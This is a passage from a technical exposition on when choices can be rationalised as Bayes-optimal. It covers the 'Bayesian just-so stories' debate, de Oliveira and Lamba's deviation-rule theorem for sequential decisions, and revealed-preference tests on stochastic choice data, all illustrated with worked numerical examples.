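If the loss function is fixed, the unrestricted claim is false. The safe 4 and the walker's reversed rule are counterexamples, and Polson and Zantedeschi discuss another. A forecaster who has seen rain on S of n days announces S/n as the probability of rain tomorrow. Her loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what then happens. After three dry days she announces 0, so her loss is infinite if it rains on the fourth. If the true frequency of rain is strictly between 0 and 1, three dry days followed by rain has positive probability, so her expected loss is infinite. A rival who announces (S + ½)/(n + 1) would announce 1/8 after three dry days, and his expected loss is always finite,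 so no prior over frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 makes her rule optimal.

If the analyst may change the loss, he can justify the forecaster's choice. Let θ be the true frequency of rain, and let the loss be the squared distance between her forecast and θ, divided by θ(1 − θ). Announcing S/n is then optimal if she starts by regarding all frequencies as equally likely. If he may choose any loss, a constant one makes every forecast optimal, just as a constant utility function made every action sequence optimal. It is therefore trivially true that any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some prior and some loss, and this claim rules out no behaviour.

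Active inference makes it easy to miss the difference, because it also represents preferences as probabilities. In their review of the theory, *Decision, Inference, and Information*, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) explain that an agent's goals are expressed as a probability distribution over observations, whose logarithm serves as a utility function. Suppose the analyst assigns a preference probability of 0.8 to receiving 4, and 0.1 each to receiving 10 and 0. The utilities are then about −0.2 for the safe option and −2.3 for either result of a bet. Leaving aside the value the theory also places on information, the safe 4 is now the best choice whatever the agent believes about the match. By setting these probabilities, the analyst has changed what she wants rather than what she believes.

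Parr and colleagues also count a wrong view of how causes produce sensations as an abnormal prior. Such a prior would justify the walker's choice if she thought her radio was usually wrong. Choosing the safe 4 under its original utilities would still be unjustified, because the lemma covers every posterior, however the agent arrived at it.

*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) uses the theorem to argue that a class of neural networks that minimise a cost function implicitly perform Bayesian inference. The theorem guarantees that some Bayesian description yields the same decisions. Such a description exists for any admissible rule, so its existence by itself is weak evidence about how a network reaches its decisions.

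*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) calls this problem an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches": any behaviour can be explained as optimal under some set of priors and some utility function, yet some behaviour, probably including that seen in drug-induced psychosis and dementia, results from inference that has broken down. An analyst who can always find a suitable prior cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent's inference has broken down.

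An observer may do better with evidence other than choices. In an experiment by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, people could accept between 9 and 35 pence or wait for a possible 80 pence, at the risk of losing everything. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how confident that person was that waiting would pay off. Changes in confidence, calculated from these estimates, matched activity in midbrain regions that use dopamine. Because the brain data might not have matched, they support the model in a way that a good fit to the choices could not.

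### The dispute over "just-so stories"

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar criticism of Bayesian theories of the mind in general. They argue that researchers adjust priors, likelihoods and utility functions after seeing the data, and could have declared people close to optimal even if the data had been different.

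Bowers and Davis's clearest example of a flexible utility function is the goalkeeper facing a penalty. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always dive early. In 2009, Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he did not dive, and that he maximises a utility function that includes this feeling. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that they wanted to concede fewer goals.

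Priors can be just as flexible. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, and a 2002 model explained this by a prior belief that things tend to move slowly. Its developers said they had no direct evidence for such a prior. Later experiments found that people often overestimate high speeds at low contrast. Two researchers, one of whom had helped develop the original model, replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit that result too.

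A third case is a reasoning task in which participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Logically they should turn over the A and the 7, but many turn over the 2 and few the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that A and 2 are the most informative cards if As and 2s are rare. Yet to fit 65 experiments on a related task, they had to assume that the corresponding events were fairly common. They answered that people interpret the rule as a conjecture in one task and an assertion in the other. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from Bayes' rule.

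Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) were among those who replied to Bowers and Davis. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, they distinguish frameworks from models. They accept that the Bayesian framework cannot be refuted, but say the same is true of the theory of evolution by natural selection, and that scientists judge frameworks by whether they lead to useful models. A particular Bayesian model makes definite assumptions and can fail. They argue that rival approaches, such as neural network models of the mind, have as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesians have to state theirs openly. They add that behaviour is optimal only relative to a stated problem, and that most Bayesian modellers want to explain behaviour, not to prove that people are optimal.

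In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) deny having claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. They object that another set of priors and likelihoods would often fit equally well, so a good fit is poor evidence for the set the researcher chose. This answers the point about openness, because stating an assumption does not test it. But the objection does not apply to models whose assumptions researchers settled independently of the behaviour they wanted to explain, which is what Bowers and Davis had originally asked for.

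Fixing the prior as well as the utility function makes many more choices refutable. With a safe option worth 6, the lemma allows all three choices in the betting example. If the analyst also knows that the agent thinks Red has a 0.8 chance of winning, only bet A, worth 8, is optimal. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students to predict, for instance, how long a man who had reached a given age would live. They took the prior from real life spans, and the students' answers were often close to the Bayesian prediction.

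Bowers and Davis reply that a simple rule using just two remembered cases fit the students' answers equally well. In later experiments the Bayesian model outperformed that rule, though they do not regard the rule as a serious rival. Even so, the students' answers could have contradicted the Bayesian prediction, whereas the goalkeepers' utility function was chosen to fit their behaviour. Whether the students applied Bayes' rule or a good shortcut is a separate question, and Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that people compute optimal solutions.

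## Which sequences of actions can no information justify?

An agent who acts more than once can learn something between actions, so a sequence she would never have chosen in advance may be a sensible response to news. De Oliveira and Lamba work out which sequences an analyst who knows her utility function still cannot justify, whatever news he assumes she received.

### An investment abandoned halfway

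In their opening example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. A project that has received both rounds returns 4 if market conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. She can stay out, invest once and pull back, or invest in both rounds.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
| Invest in both rounds | 2 | −2 |

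If she invests and then pulls back, she loses 1, whereas by staying out she would have lost nothing, whatever the conditions. A critic might call her incompetent because her action sequence is apparently dominated, which means that another sequence, or a lottery over sequences, does strictly better in every state.

The critic has overlooked that the executive may have expected to learn more after the first round. Suppose she thought good and bad conditions equally likely, and knew that a report after that round would reveal which it was. After a good report she would invest again and end up with 2. After a bad one she would pull back and lose 1, since going on would lose 2. Before the first round, investing was therefore worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, which is more than she could get by staying out. So she was right to invest at first and to stop after the bad report. A more pessimistic executive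 could have reached the same even odds after early good news.

The critic compared pulling back with staying out and ignored the 2 the investor would have earned after a good report. She never received that 2, but she invested because she might have. This explanation fails if the analyst knows that no news could have reached her between the rounds. She would then in effect have chosen the whole sequence at the start, and no belief justifies that choice.

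New information can also explain why someone finishes a task that leaves her worse off than if she had never started. De Oliveira and Lamba discuss a two-round version of a model that Ely and Szydlowski published in 2020. Suppose an employee earns a reward of 3 for completing a task, and each round of effort lowers her payoff by 2. An easy task takes one round and a hard task takes two. If she works for both rounds, her payoff is −1 whether the task was easy or hard, so this sequence too is apparently dominated. But suppose she first thinks the task is easy with probability 0.6, and will find out after one round. Her expected payoff from starting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so she starts. If the task proves hard, finishing it adds 3 − 2 = 1 to her payoff, so she works the second round. She considers only future effort and reward at each step, though an observer might suspect that she continued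 because she could not bear to waste the effort already spent.

Apparent dominance is still a useful first check. If a sequence is not apparently dominated, then by the one-shot lemma some belief justifies it even if the agent learns nothing. Every sequence that no information can justify is therefore apparently dominated, but the chief executive's case shows that information can justify some apparently dominated sequences.

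With small changes to her payoffs, no information could justify investing and then pulling back. If a penalty raised the cost of pulling back from 1 to 3, investing again would always be better, because it loses at most 2. If investing in both rounds lost 0.5 even in good conditions, every plan that began with an investment would lose money, so no belief about conditions could justify the first investment. A general test therefore has to detect a mistake in either round.

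### A firm that waits

In another of their examples, a firm has to bet on one of two technologies, X or Y. A bet on the technology that succeeds is worth 5, and a bet on the other is worth 3. The firm can wait before betting, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor d between 0 and 1.

| | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X now | 5 | 3 |
| Bet on Y now | 3 | 5 |
| Wait, then bet on X | 5d | 3d |
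| Wait, then bet on Y | 3d | 5d |

Both sequences that begin with waiting are apparently dominated, because making the same bet immediately pays more in either state. Waiting might still be sensible if the firm expects to learn which technology will succeed. An analyst who sees the firm wait asks how small d must be before no such expectation could explain the delay.

A rough answer compares the best result of waiting with the worst result of betting now. A firm that waits gets at most 5d, and a firm that bets on X now gets at least 3. If d is below 3/5, then 5d is less than 3, and waiting is a mistake whatever the firm expects to learn.

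The analyst can do better by considering a coin toss. A firm that tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on X and betting on Y now has an expected payoff of 4 in either state, so waiting is a mistake whenever 5d < 4, or d < 4/5. As in the one-shot case, at least one of the immediate bets must be as good as the toss, but the analyst cannot say which one the firm should have made without knowing its belief. If d is 0.7, for instance, waiting may bring 3.5, while betting on X now may bring only 3.

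No argument can raise the bound above 4/5. Suppose d is at least 4/5, the firm starts out thinking that X and Y are equally likely to succeed, and it will learn the answer if it waits. Waiting is then worth 5d, which is at least 4, and either immediate bet is worth exactly 4. Waiting is optimal, so the analyst can rationalise it exactly when d is 4/5 or more. (If he does not know d, he can use the same bound to estimate it.)

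An imperfect signal can also justify waiting. With an even prior and a signal that is right with probability r whichever technology succeeds, waiting is worth d(3 + 2r). At d = 0.9, this reaches 4 when r is about 0.72. A less reliable signal would not have justified the wait.

### Deviation rules

The coin toss let the analyst rule out every information structure without examining any of them. De Oliveira and Lamba generalise this argument. Their method is easiest to picture with an adviser who knows the agent's utility function but none of her information. Just before each action, she tells him what she is about to do, and he tells her what to do instead, perhaps after tossing a coin. She follows his advice but keeps reporting what she would have done under her original plan.

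The adviser's instructions form a deviation rule D. For every action sequence a that the agent might have followed, D gives a lottery D(a) over the sequences she follows instead. The probability that she follows b when she would have followed a is D(b | a).

The rule must also be adapted, because the adviser cannot respond to an intention that he has not yet heard. Let a₁, …, a_T be the intended actions and b₁, …, b_T the replacements. For every date t, the sum

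Σ D(b₁, …, b_T | a₁, …, a_T), taken over all possible b_{t+1}, …, b_T,

must not depend on a_{t+1}, …, a_T. In other words, the chances of the first t replacements depend only on the first t intentions.

This requirement protects the chief executive from her critic. He would like to tell her to stay out whenever she is going to invest and then pull back. But when she is about to make the first investment, she may not know whether she will pull back, so she cannot follow his advice. If he instead told her to stay out whenever she is about to invest, she would also miss the occasions when she would have gone on to earn 2.

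The firm cannot use the advice "bet now on whatever you would choose after waiting" either. If it could, waiting would be a mistake for every d below 1. It can follow the advice "if you are about to wait, toss a coin and bet now, but if you are about to bet, go ahead". (The preprint contains a misprint here: it turns an immediate bet on X into a bet on Y. The rule has to leave immediate bets alone, since the switch would cost the firm 2 if X succeeded.)

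### True dominance

A deviation rule D dominates an action sequence a if

u(D(a), ω) > u(a, ω) for every state ω, and

u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every action sequence b and every state ω,

where u(D(a), ω) is the expected utility of the lottery D(a) in state ω. The rule must therefore improve on the observed sequence in every state, and must never make the agent worse off when she would have followed some other sequence. An action sequence is truly dominated if some adapted deviation rule dominates it.

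De Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem is that an action sequence cannot be rationalised if and only if it is truly dominated. There is therefore always either a prior and an information structure under which the agent's actions make sense, or a deviation rule that proves they cannot be rationalised.

For the chief executive, no deviation rule exists. Investing in both rounds in good conditions earns 2, the highest payoff in the table. A rule that never makes her worse off must keep that sequence unchanged, so it cannot change the first investment whenever she intends to make it. After that, she can only pull back or invest again, and in bad conditions neither leaves her with more than −1. Therefore, no rule can do better in every state than pulling back after the first investment.

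The coin toss gives the firm 4, whereas waiting gives at most 5d, and the rule doesn't change immediate bets. Both waiting sequences are therefore truly dominated when d is below 4/5. When the agent acts only once, every rule is adapted and the adviser can change one action without changing the others, so the theorem reduces to the one-shot lemma.

Sometimes two actions are each justifiable alone but a mistake together. Suppose a gambler chooses between two bookmakers, North and South, and later bets on one of two teams, Red or Blue, in a match that cannot end in a draw. She may hear news about the teams before each choice.

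| | Red wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|
| North, bet on Red | 3 | 1 |
| North, bet on Blue | 0 | 2 |
| South, bet on Red | 3 | 1 |
| South, bet on Blue | 1 | 3 |

The bookmakers offer the same terms on Red, but South pays 1 more on Blue in either state. Going to North is reasonable for a gambler who is certain she will bet on Red. Once she is at North, betting on Blue is reasonable if she thinks Blue is likely enough to win. But no information can justify doing both, because if there was any chance that she would bet on Blue, she should have gone to South.

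The deviation rule "go to South, then place the bet you would have placed at North" proves this. The rule is adapted because she chooses her bet only after she arrives. The adviser would fail if he had to ignore which bet she later intended to place. To leave her no worse off when she would have bet on Red at North, he would have to make her bet on Red at South every time. She would then get 1 instead of 2 when she would have bet on Blue and Blue wins.

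De Oliveira and Lamba use a decision tree with this structure to compare their test with an older one based on Roger Myerson's 1986 definition of "codominated" actions, which an analyst finds by examining one period at a time. In the gambler's problem, neither going to North nor betting on Blue there is codominated, so Myerson's test does not detect the conflict between them.

### Why the theorem holds

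One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that a deviation rule D dominates a, and that the agent has a strategy σ that leads her to follow a with positive probability. She could follow the adviser instead, which means working out at each date what σ prescribes and then applying D. This combined plan, written D∘σ, uses only the signals she has received so far, because both σ and D are adapted. Let γ(b, ω) be the probability that σ leads her to follow b and the state is ω. By switching to D∘σ she gains

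G(γ, D) = Σ_b Σ_ω γ(b, ω) [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)]

No term in this sum is negative, and the terms for a have a positive total. Her strategy σ was therefore not optimal. This argument works for any prior and any information structure, so no analyst can rationalise a.

The proof of the other direction starts from a sequence a that no analyst can rationalise and must produce a deviation rule. This is difficult because the analyst may invent signals of any kind, and different signals might require different rules. De Oliveira and Lamba deal with this in two stages.

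They begin by simplifying the signals. Suppose that an assistant reads the agent's signals for her, works out what her optimal strategy σ prescribes, and passes on only the recommended action. She loses nothing by obeying. She can disobey only by following some deviation rule D, and if she could gain by doing so, she could have gained in the original problem by following D∘σ, so σ would not have been optimal. Therefore, if the analyst can rationalise a sequence, he can do so with an agent who receives recommendations as signals and obeys them. They call this the obedience principle.

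The obedience principle is a case of the revelation principle, which Myerson and Françoise Forges developed for games with communication. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that when people act in several stages, the revelation principle does not always hold for sequential equilibrium, a standard solution concept that requires sensible behaviour even after unexpected moves. The paper also shows that the principle holds in games with a single agent, the case that matters here.

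With recommendations as signals, a prior and an information structure amount to a single joint distribution γ over action sequences and states. The assumption that no analyst can rationalise a then becomes:

for every γ that gives a positive probability, there is a rule D with G(γ, D) > 0.

The theorem needs the stronger statement that one rule works for every such γ. In the one-shot case, the min–max theorem gave this stronger statement because the agent's gain could not shrink towards zero. But here, if the gambler would bet on Blue at North with probability ε and on Red otherwise, her gain from the adviser is only ε, and the analyst can make ε as small as he likes.

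De Oliveira and Lamba therefore prove a "switching lemma" for sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, some of which may be strict.

1. Every deviation rule is a mixture of finitely many basic rules D₁, …, D_J. If none of the basic rules gained anything against some γ, no mixture of them would either. By assumption, then, no γ that gives a positive probability satisfies G(γ, D_j) ≤ 0 for all j at once.
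2. The conditions on γ and the J conditions G(γ, D_j) ≤ 0 together form a system of linear inequalities with no solution. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin proved in 1936 guarantees that such a system contains a visible contradiction. Someone can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative weights, add them up, and obtain something like 0 < 0.
3. The conditions on γ do not contradict each other, so some of the weight must fall on the conditions G(γ, D_j) ≤ 0. Scale those weights so that they add up to one, and use them as probabilities for mixing the basic rules. The mixed rule D has G(γ, D) > 0 for every γ that gives a positive probability.

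This single rule, D, truly dominates a, which requires a positive gain on a in every state and no negative gain on any other sequence in any state. For the first requirement, let γ put all its probability on a and one state. The gain is positive, so D improves on a in that state, and the same argument applies to every other state. For the second, let γ put a tiny probability ε on a and the rest on another sequence b in some state. The total gain is positive however small ε is, so the gain on b cannot be negative.

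### Finding a deviation rule

An analyst does not need ingenuity to find the right rule. The conditions on D are all linear, so he can search for one with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The program that de Oliveira and Lamba give for an observed sequence a is:

maximise k over all deviation rules D and all numbers k, subject to

Σ_c D(c | b) [u(c, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every sequence b and state ω, and

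Σ_c D(c | a) [u(c, ω) − u(a, ω)] ≥ k for every state ω.

Here k is the improvement on a that the rule guarantees in the worst state. A rule that changes nothing achieves k = 0, so the maximum k is never negative. If it is positive, a is truly dominated, and the program's solution is a rule that proves it. If it is zero, some information justifies a.

If the firm with d = 0.7 waited and then bet on X, the fair coin guarantees an improvement of only 0.5, because it gives 4 where the firm might have had 3.5. The program finds a better rule, under which a firm about to wait instead bets now, on X with probability 3/4 and on Y with probability 1/4. This is worth 4.5 if X succeeds and 3.5 if Y does, compared with 3.5 and 2.1 for the observed sequence, so the guaranteed improvement k is 1. The rule cannot favour X any further, because a firm that would have waited and then bet correctly on Y already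 only breaks even. At d = 0.9 the maximum k is zero.

The program can become very large. With two actions in each of ten periods, there are 1,024 action sequences and D has more than a million entries. But many of the possible rules don't matter. In the chief executive's problem, there are 27 ways to replace each of the three sequences with one of the three, and only three of these rules are relevant. De Oliveira and Lamba report from a companion paper that in stopping problems with two actions per period, an analyst testing a single sequence needs to consider only as many rules as there are periods.

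An analyst who cannot complete the search can still reject a sequence by finding one successful deviation rule. Failing to find one does not show that the sequence can be justified, since an untried rule might succeed.

### Greater risk aversion makes more sequences justifiable

The safe bet in the one-shot case became justifiable when the agent was risk averse. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that, similarly, if no information can justify a sequence of actions for one agent, none can justify it for a less risk-averse agent. Weinstein (2016) and Battigalli et al. (2016) had already proved this for static problems.

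Let u be the utility function of the more risk-averse agent. The other agent's utility function is v(a, ω) = f(u(a, ω)) for some increasing convex function f, whose graph curves upwards. Suppose that a is truly dominated under u, and let D be the rule that dominates it. Then for every sequence b and state ω,

v(D(b), ω) = Σ_c D(c | b) f(u(c, ω)) ≥ f(u(D(b), ω)) ≥ f(u(b, ω)) = v(b, ω)

The first inequality is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The second holds because D makes nothing worse under u and f is increasing, and it is strict when b = a. D therefore dominates a under v too. Intuitively, a deviation rule may replace a definite outcome with a lottery, and an agent who minds risk less will like that lottery at least as much.

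Suppose that the waiting firm's payoffs are in millions of pounds, that waiting multiplies the money by d, and that the firm's utility is the square root of the money. Tossing a coin and betting now has an expected utility of (√5 + √3)/2, or about 1.98, the same as receiving £3.94 million for certain. A firm that expects to learn the answer can justify waiting if 5d is at least 3.94, so the effect is to lower the bound on d from 0.8 to about 0.79.

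With much stronger risk aversion, the coin toss would be worth little more than its worst result of £3 million, and the bound would approach 3/5. The rough argument that compared 5d with 3 therefore still rules out waiting by any firm that prefers more money to less, even if the analyst knows nothing about the firm's attitude to risk.

The corollary is about utility functions, but its proof uses only deviation rules. De Oliveira and Lamba know of no proof that works directly with information structures. Without the theorem, for each information structure that justifies a sequence for the bolder agent, an analyst would have to find another that justifies it for the more cautious one.

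### When actions bring information

The theorem assumes finitely many periods, actions, states and signals. It also assumes a known utility function, which may depend in any way on the whole action sequence and the state.

A more restrictive assumption is that the agent's actions do not affect her information. The walker hears the same forecast whether or not she has picked up her umbrella. The proof relies on this because the agent must keep track of her original plan while following the adviser. If departing from the plan changed what she later heard, she might no longer know what she would have done. The assumption excludes anyone who acts partly to learn, such as a company that runs a pilot project or a shopper who buys a small jar before a large one.

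De Oliveira and Lamba had circulated the theorem by February 2019, and others extended it while the two were still revising their paper. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, derived a version for information that may depend on past actions. Their paper appeared in a journal as *Information design in multistage games* (2023). The original paper had not appeared in a journal by mid-2026, when RePEc's *Henrique de Oliveira*, his page in an index of economics research, listed it only as a working paper.

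An example from Makris and Renou, retold here as a story about a gardener, shows the difference. She has two beds to plant, one after the other, and sees no results until the end of the season. Camellias thrive only in acid soil and lavender only in alkaline soil. A bed that thrives is worth 1, and a failed or empty bed is worth 0. She leaves the first bed empty and plants camellias in the second.

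If what she learns about the soil doesn't depend on what she plants, she wastes the first bed by leaving it empty. She could toss a coin between camellias and lavender for that bed, which would gain her ½ on average in either kind of soil and lose her nothing later, so her action sequence is truly dominated.

But suppose she can have the soil tested only if she leaves the first bed empty. She then plants the second bed correctly and gets 1 in total. If she thinks the two kinds of soil are equally likely and plants both beds without a test, she expects ½ from each, which also totals 1. Leaving the first bed empty is therefore optimal, but only tied with planting it. The definition allows ties, but this justification would fail if the second bed were worth slightly less than the first. With a third bed, testing would be clearly better, giving 2 instead of an expected 1.5.

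Makris and Renou replace true dominance with a stricter condition, which they call sure dominance. The adviser can no longer count on the agent to hear what she would have heard under her original plan. His advice has to pay off whatever she hears after she departs from it. Let ρ be a plan for making recommendations that may depend on what she has done so far, and let ρ(b) be the recommendations she receives if she actually follows b. An action sequence a* is surely dominated if there is a deviation rule D such that

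u(a, ω) ≤ Σ_b D(b | ρ(b)) u(b, ω)

for every sequence a, every state ω, and every ρ that goes on recommending a for as long as she follows it, with a strict inequality when a is a*. Their theorem states that an action sequence can be rationalised by some information, possibly dependent on actions, if and only if it is not surely dominated. (The 2021 version defined the condition slightly differently, because it did not let recommendations after a departure respond to the agent's further choices.)

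If ρ does not depend on the agent's actions, the formula reduces to true dominance. Every surely dominated sequence is therefore truly dominated, but some truly dominated sequences, like the gardener's, are not surely dominated. Allowing information to depend on actions can only enlarge the set of sequences the analyst can justify.

In some problems the set stays the same. A firm that bets on a technology at once has no further decision to make, so what it would have heard afterwards doesn't matter, and the bound on d remains 4/5. The set does change in the gambler's problem if the staff at North know who will win and tell their customers, while a gambler who goes to South hears nothing. If she thinks the teams are evenly matched, she expects 2.5 at North, where she will bet correctly and get 3 or 2, but only 2 at South. Going to North and then betting on Blue now makes sense, so the analyst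 cannot call it a mistake until he knows where she could have learned who would win.

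## How much more can be tested with data on many decisions?

A chief executive who invests in a project once and then pulls back may have received bad news. If 90 of 100 chief executives do the same, bad news is a weaker explanation, because hardly any of them earned the return that made starting worthwhile. An analyst with data on many decisions can use how often agents follow each sequence of actions, as well as which sequences they follow. How much this adds depends on what else the analyst records and on whether the agents learned from separate sources.

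### Recording actions together with states

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. She earns 1 if she chooses A in state 1 or B in state 2, and 0 otherwise. The analyst does not know what information she has, but he learns the true state after each decision. He finds that she chooses A 70 per cent of the time in state 1 and 40 per cent in state 2. Whether she could be choosing rationally depends on how common the two states are. The table shows 100 decisions, first when the states are equally likely and then when state 1 has a probability of 0.8.

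| | Even odds: state 1 | Even odds: state 2 | 0.8 chance: state 1 | 0.8 chance: state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 35 | 20 | 56 | 8 |
| Chooses B | 15 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

When the two states are equally likely, she is right 35 of the 55 times she chooses A and 30 of the 45 times she chooses B. She would do worse if she replaced either action with the other. When state 1 has a 0.8 chance, she is right only 12 of the 36 times she chooses B. A would have been right the other 24 times, so she should have chosen A in all 36 cases.

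Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call this requirement "no improving action switches". Let γ(a, ω) be the share of decisions in which the agent chose a and the state was ω. For every action a that she chooses and every alternative b, the data must satisfy

Σ_ω γ(a, ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0

An analyst who knows the utility function can explain the data as optimal choice under some information if and only if this condition holds. The agent's information may have varied, but each time she chose B, it had to be at least as good as A given what she knew. B must therefore be at least as good on average over all those occasions. Conversely, if the condition holds, the analyst can suppose that the agent's only signals are "choose A" and "choose B", arriving as often in each state as she chose those actions, and it is then optimal for her to follow them.

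The agent doesn't have to be right most of the time in every state. If the two states are equally likely, she could choose A 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 70 per cent of the time in state 2. She would usually be wrong in state 2, but A would still be right in 56 per cent of the cases where she chose it, and B in 75 per cent.

A simpler check compares her results with those of always choosing the same action. With two actions this is equivalent to the full condition, but with three it can miss mistakes. Suppose there are three equally likely states, each with its own correct action. She always chooses correctly in state 1. In state 2, she chooses the action for state 3 in 60 per cent of cases, and in state 3 she chooses the action for state 2 equally often. She passes the check because she is right 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with one-third if she always chose the same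 action. But she could do better by switching to the action for state 3 whenever she was about to choose the action for state 2.

Caplin and Martin ask whether any utility function over the prizes satisfies the condition, excluding those that make the agent indifferent between all the prizes, so the analyst doesn't need to know her utility function. In the example with an 0.8 chance of state 1, the only prizes are 1 and 0. An agent who chooses A 40 per cent of the time in state 2 would have to choose it at least 85 per cent of the time in state 1 if she prefers 1, and at most 10 per cent of the time if she prefers 0. The observed rate in state 1 is 70 per cent, so neither preference satisfies the condition.

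The analyst could still rationalise her choices by letting the utility of a prize depend on the state. Her choices would pass the test if being right in state 2 were worth between two and seven times as much to her as being right in state 1. A doctor who often treats healthy patients may have preferences like this, because missing an illness is worse than giving an unnecessary treatment.

The condition is weaker if the analyst sees only which prizes people end up with, and not how the options looked to them. Caplin and Martin show that the analyst then only needs to find a utility function under which people do better, on average, than they would by picking blindly from each set of prizes. This allows some surprising reversals, in which adding a third prize changes an agent's choice between the first two. Suppose three prizes are worth 10, 6 and 0, and an agent cannot tell the best from the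 worst. Offered only the 10 and the 6, she takes the 10. Offered all three, she takes the 6, because a guess between the other two is worth only 5 on average.

All these tests assume that the agent knows how her perceptions relate to the results of her choices, even if those perceptions are poor. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Caplin and Martin justify it by supposing she has learned from long experience. Without it, they note, some distorted view of reality could explain any pattern of behaviour.

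### When attention is costly

An agent who chooses how much attention to pay should also direct it to what matters for her decision. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean gave a condition for this, called "no improving attention cycles", which applies to several decision problems at once. The condition allows the agent to choose any information. The analyst does not need to know the cost of that information, but the cost must be the same function of the information in every problem.

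Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 in one problem and 10 in another, and both have two equally likely states. The agent is right 80 per cent of the time when the stake is 1 and 60 per cent of the time when it is 10. Neither set of choices contains an improving action switch. But her expected winnings are 0.8 + 6 = 6.8, and if she had swapped her attention between the two problems, they would have been 0.6 + 8 = 8.6. The total cost of attention would have been the same, so no cost function can rationalise her choices.

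Let J(α, u) be the expected utility of an agent who makes the best use of information α in a problem with utility function u. If she chose information α₁, …, α_m in problems with utility functions u₁, …, u_m, the condition is

Σ_i [J(α_i, u_i) − J(α_{i+1}, u_i)] ≥ 0

where α_{m+1} means α₁. The same must hold for every selection of the problems, in any order. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy derive it by writing down, for each problem, that the agent preferred the information she chose to the information she chose in the next one, after subtracting the costs. When they add these inequalities around the cycle, every cost appears once with each sign and cancels.

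They also consider a weaker condition that lets the importance of winnings relative to the cost of attention differ between problems. The agent in the example would pass if a unit of winnings mattered at least ten times as much to her in the small problem as in the large one. An analyst who allows this strange preference can no longer object to her choices. Even under the stricter condition, the analyst learns little about the shape of the cost function, because if any cost function fits, so does a convex one under which better information never costs less. Similarly, Afriat's theorem always allows a concave utility function.

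### Recording whole sequences

The no-improving-action-switches condition would give the wrong result if the analyst treated a whole sequence of actions as one action. It would reject every executive who invested and then pulled back, even though she may not have known at the start that she would pull back.

De Oliveira and Lamba therefore replace action switches with deviation rules, which use only what the agent intended up to that date. Let γ(a, ω) now be the share of cases in which agents followed action sequence a and the state was ω. The analyst can rationalise these data if and only if no deviation rule D achieves

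Σ_a Σ_ω γ(a, ω) [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0

When the analyst sees only one sequence, a successful rule can never make the agent worse off. With data on many decisions, it may do so in some cases if the agent gains more in others, because the analyst knows how common each case is. The proof is also simpler, because the observed frequencies already specify how the recommended actions depend on the state. The analyst only has to check whether an agent would obey them.

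Suppose 100 chief executives all invest in the first round, each in a separate project, and the analyst later learns the market conditions.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, then pull back | 10 | 50 |
| Invest in both rounds | 30 | 10 |

Their second decisions are sensible. The 60 who pulled back lost 60 in total but would have lost 80 by going on, and the 40 who went on made 40 but would have lost 40 by pulling back. However, the whole group lost 20, and they would have lost nothing by staying out. The first investment was therefore a mistake on average, although information could justify each action sequence on its own.

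### Recording actions without states

An analyst may see how companies invest without ever learning what market conditions they faced. To reject their behaviour, he then needs a deviation rule that would have helped under any pattern of conditions compatible with what he saw. Let f(a) be the share of agents who follow sequence a. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that he cannot rationalise these shares if and only if some deviation rule D satisfies

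Σ_a f(a) min_ω [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0

For each action sequence, this formula uses the state in which the rule does worst. It then averages over sequences, so a large gain on a common sequence can make up for a loss on a rare one.

The rule "stay out whenever you are about to invest" gives a limit for the chief executives. It gains 1 for each executive who would have pulled back, in either state. At worst it loses 2 for each one who would have invested twice, which happens if conditions are good. If everyone invests at first and a share f then pulls back, the rule guarantees an average gain of

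f − 2(1 − f) = 3f − 2

This is positive when f is above 2/3, so at most two-thirds of chief executives can rationally invest and then pull back. If some stay out from the start, the limit is two-thirds of those who invest.

De Oliveira and Lamba construct an information structure to show that the share can reach two-thirds. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and no news arrives before the first round. A report then arrives that is always unfavourable in bad conditions and favourable with probability 2/3 in good conditions.

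1. The report is unfavourable with probability ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 2/3.
2. After an unfavourable report, the probability of good conditions is 1/4. Investing again is then worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as pulling back.
3. Before the first round, investing is worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, the same as staying out.

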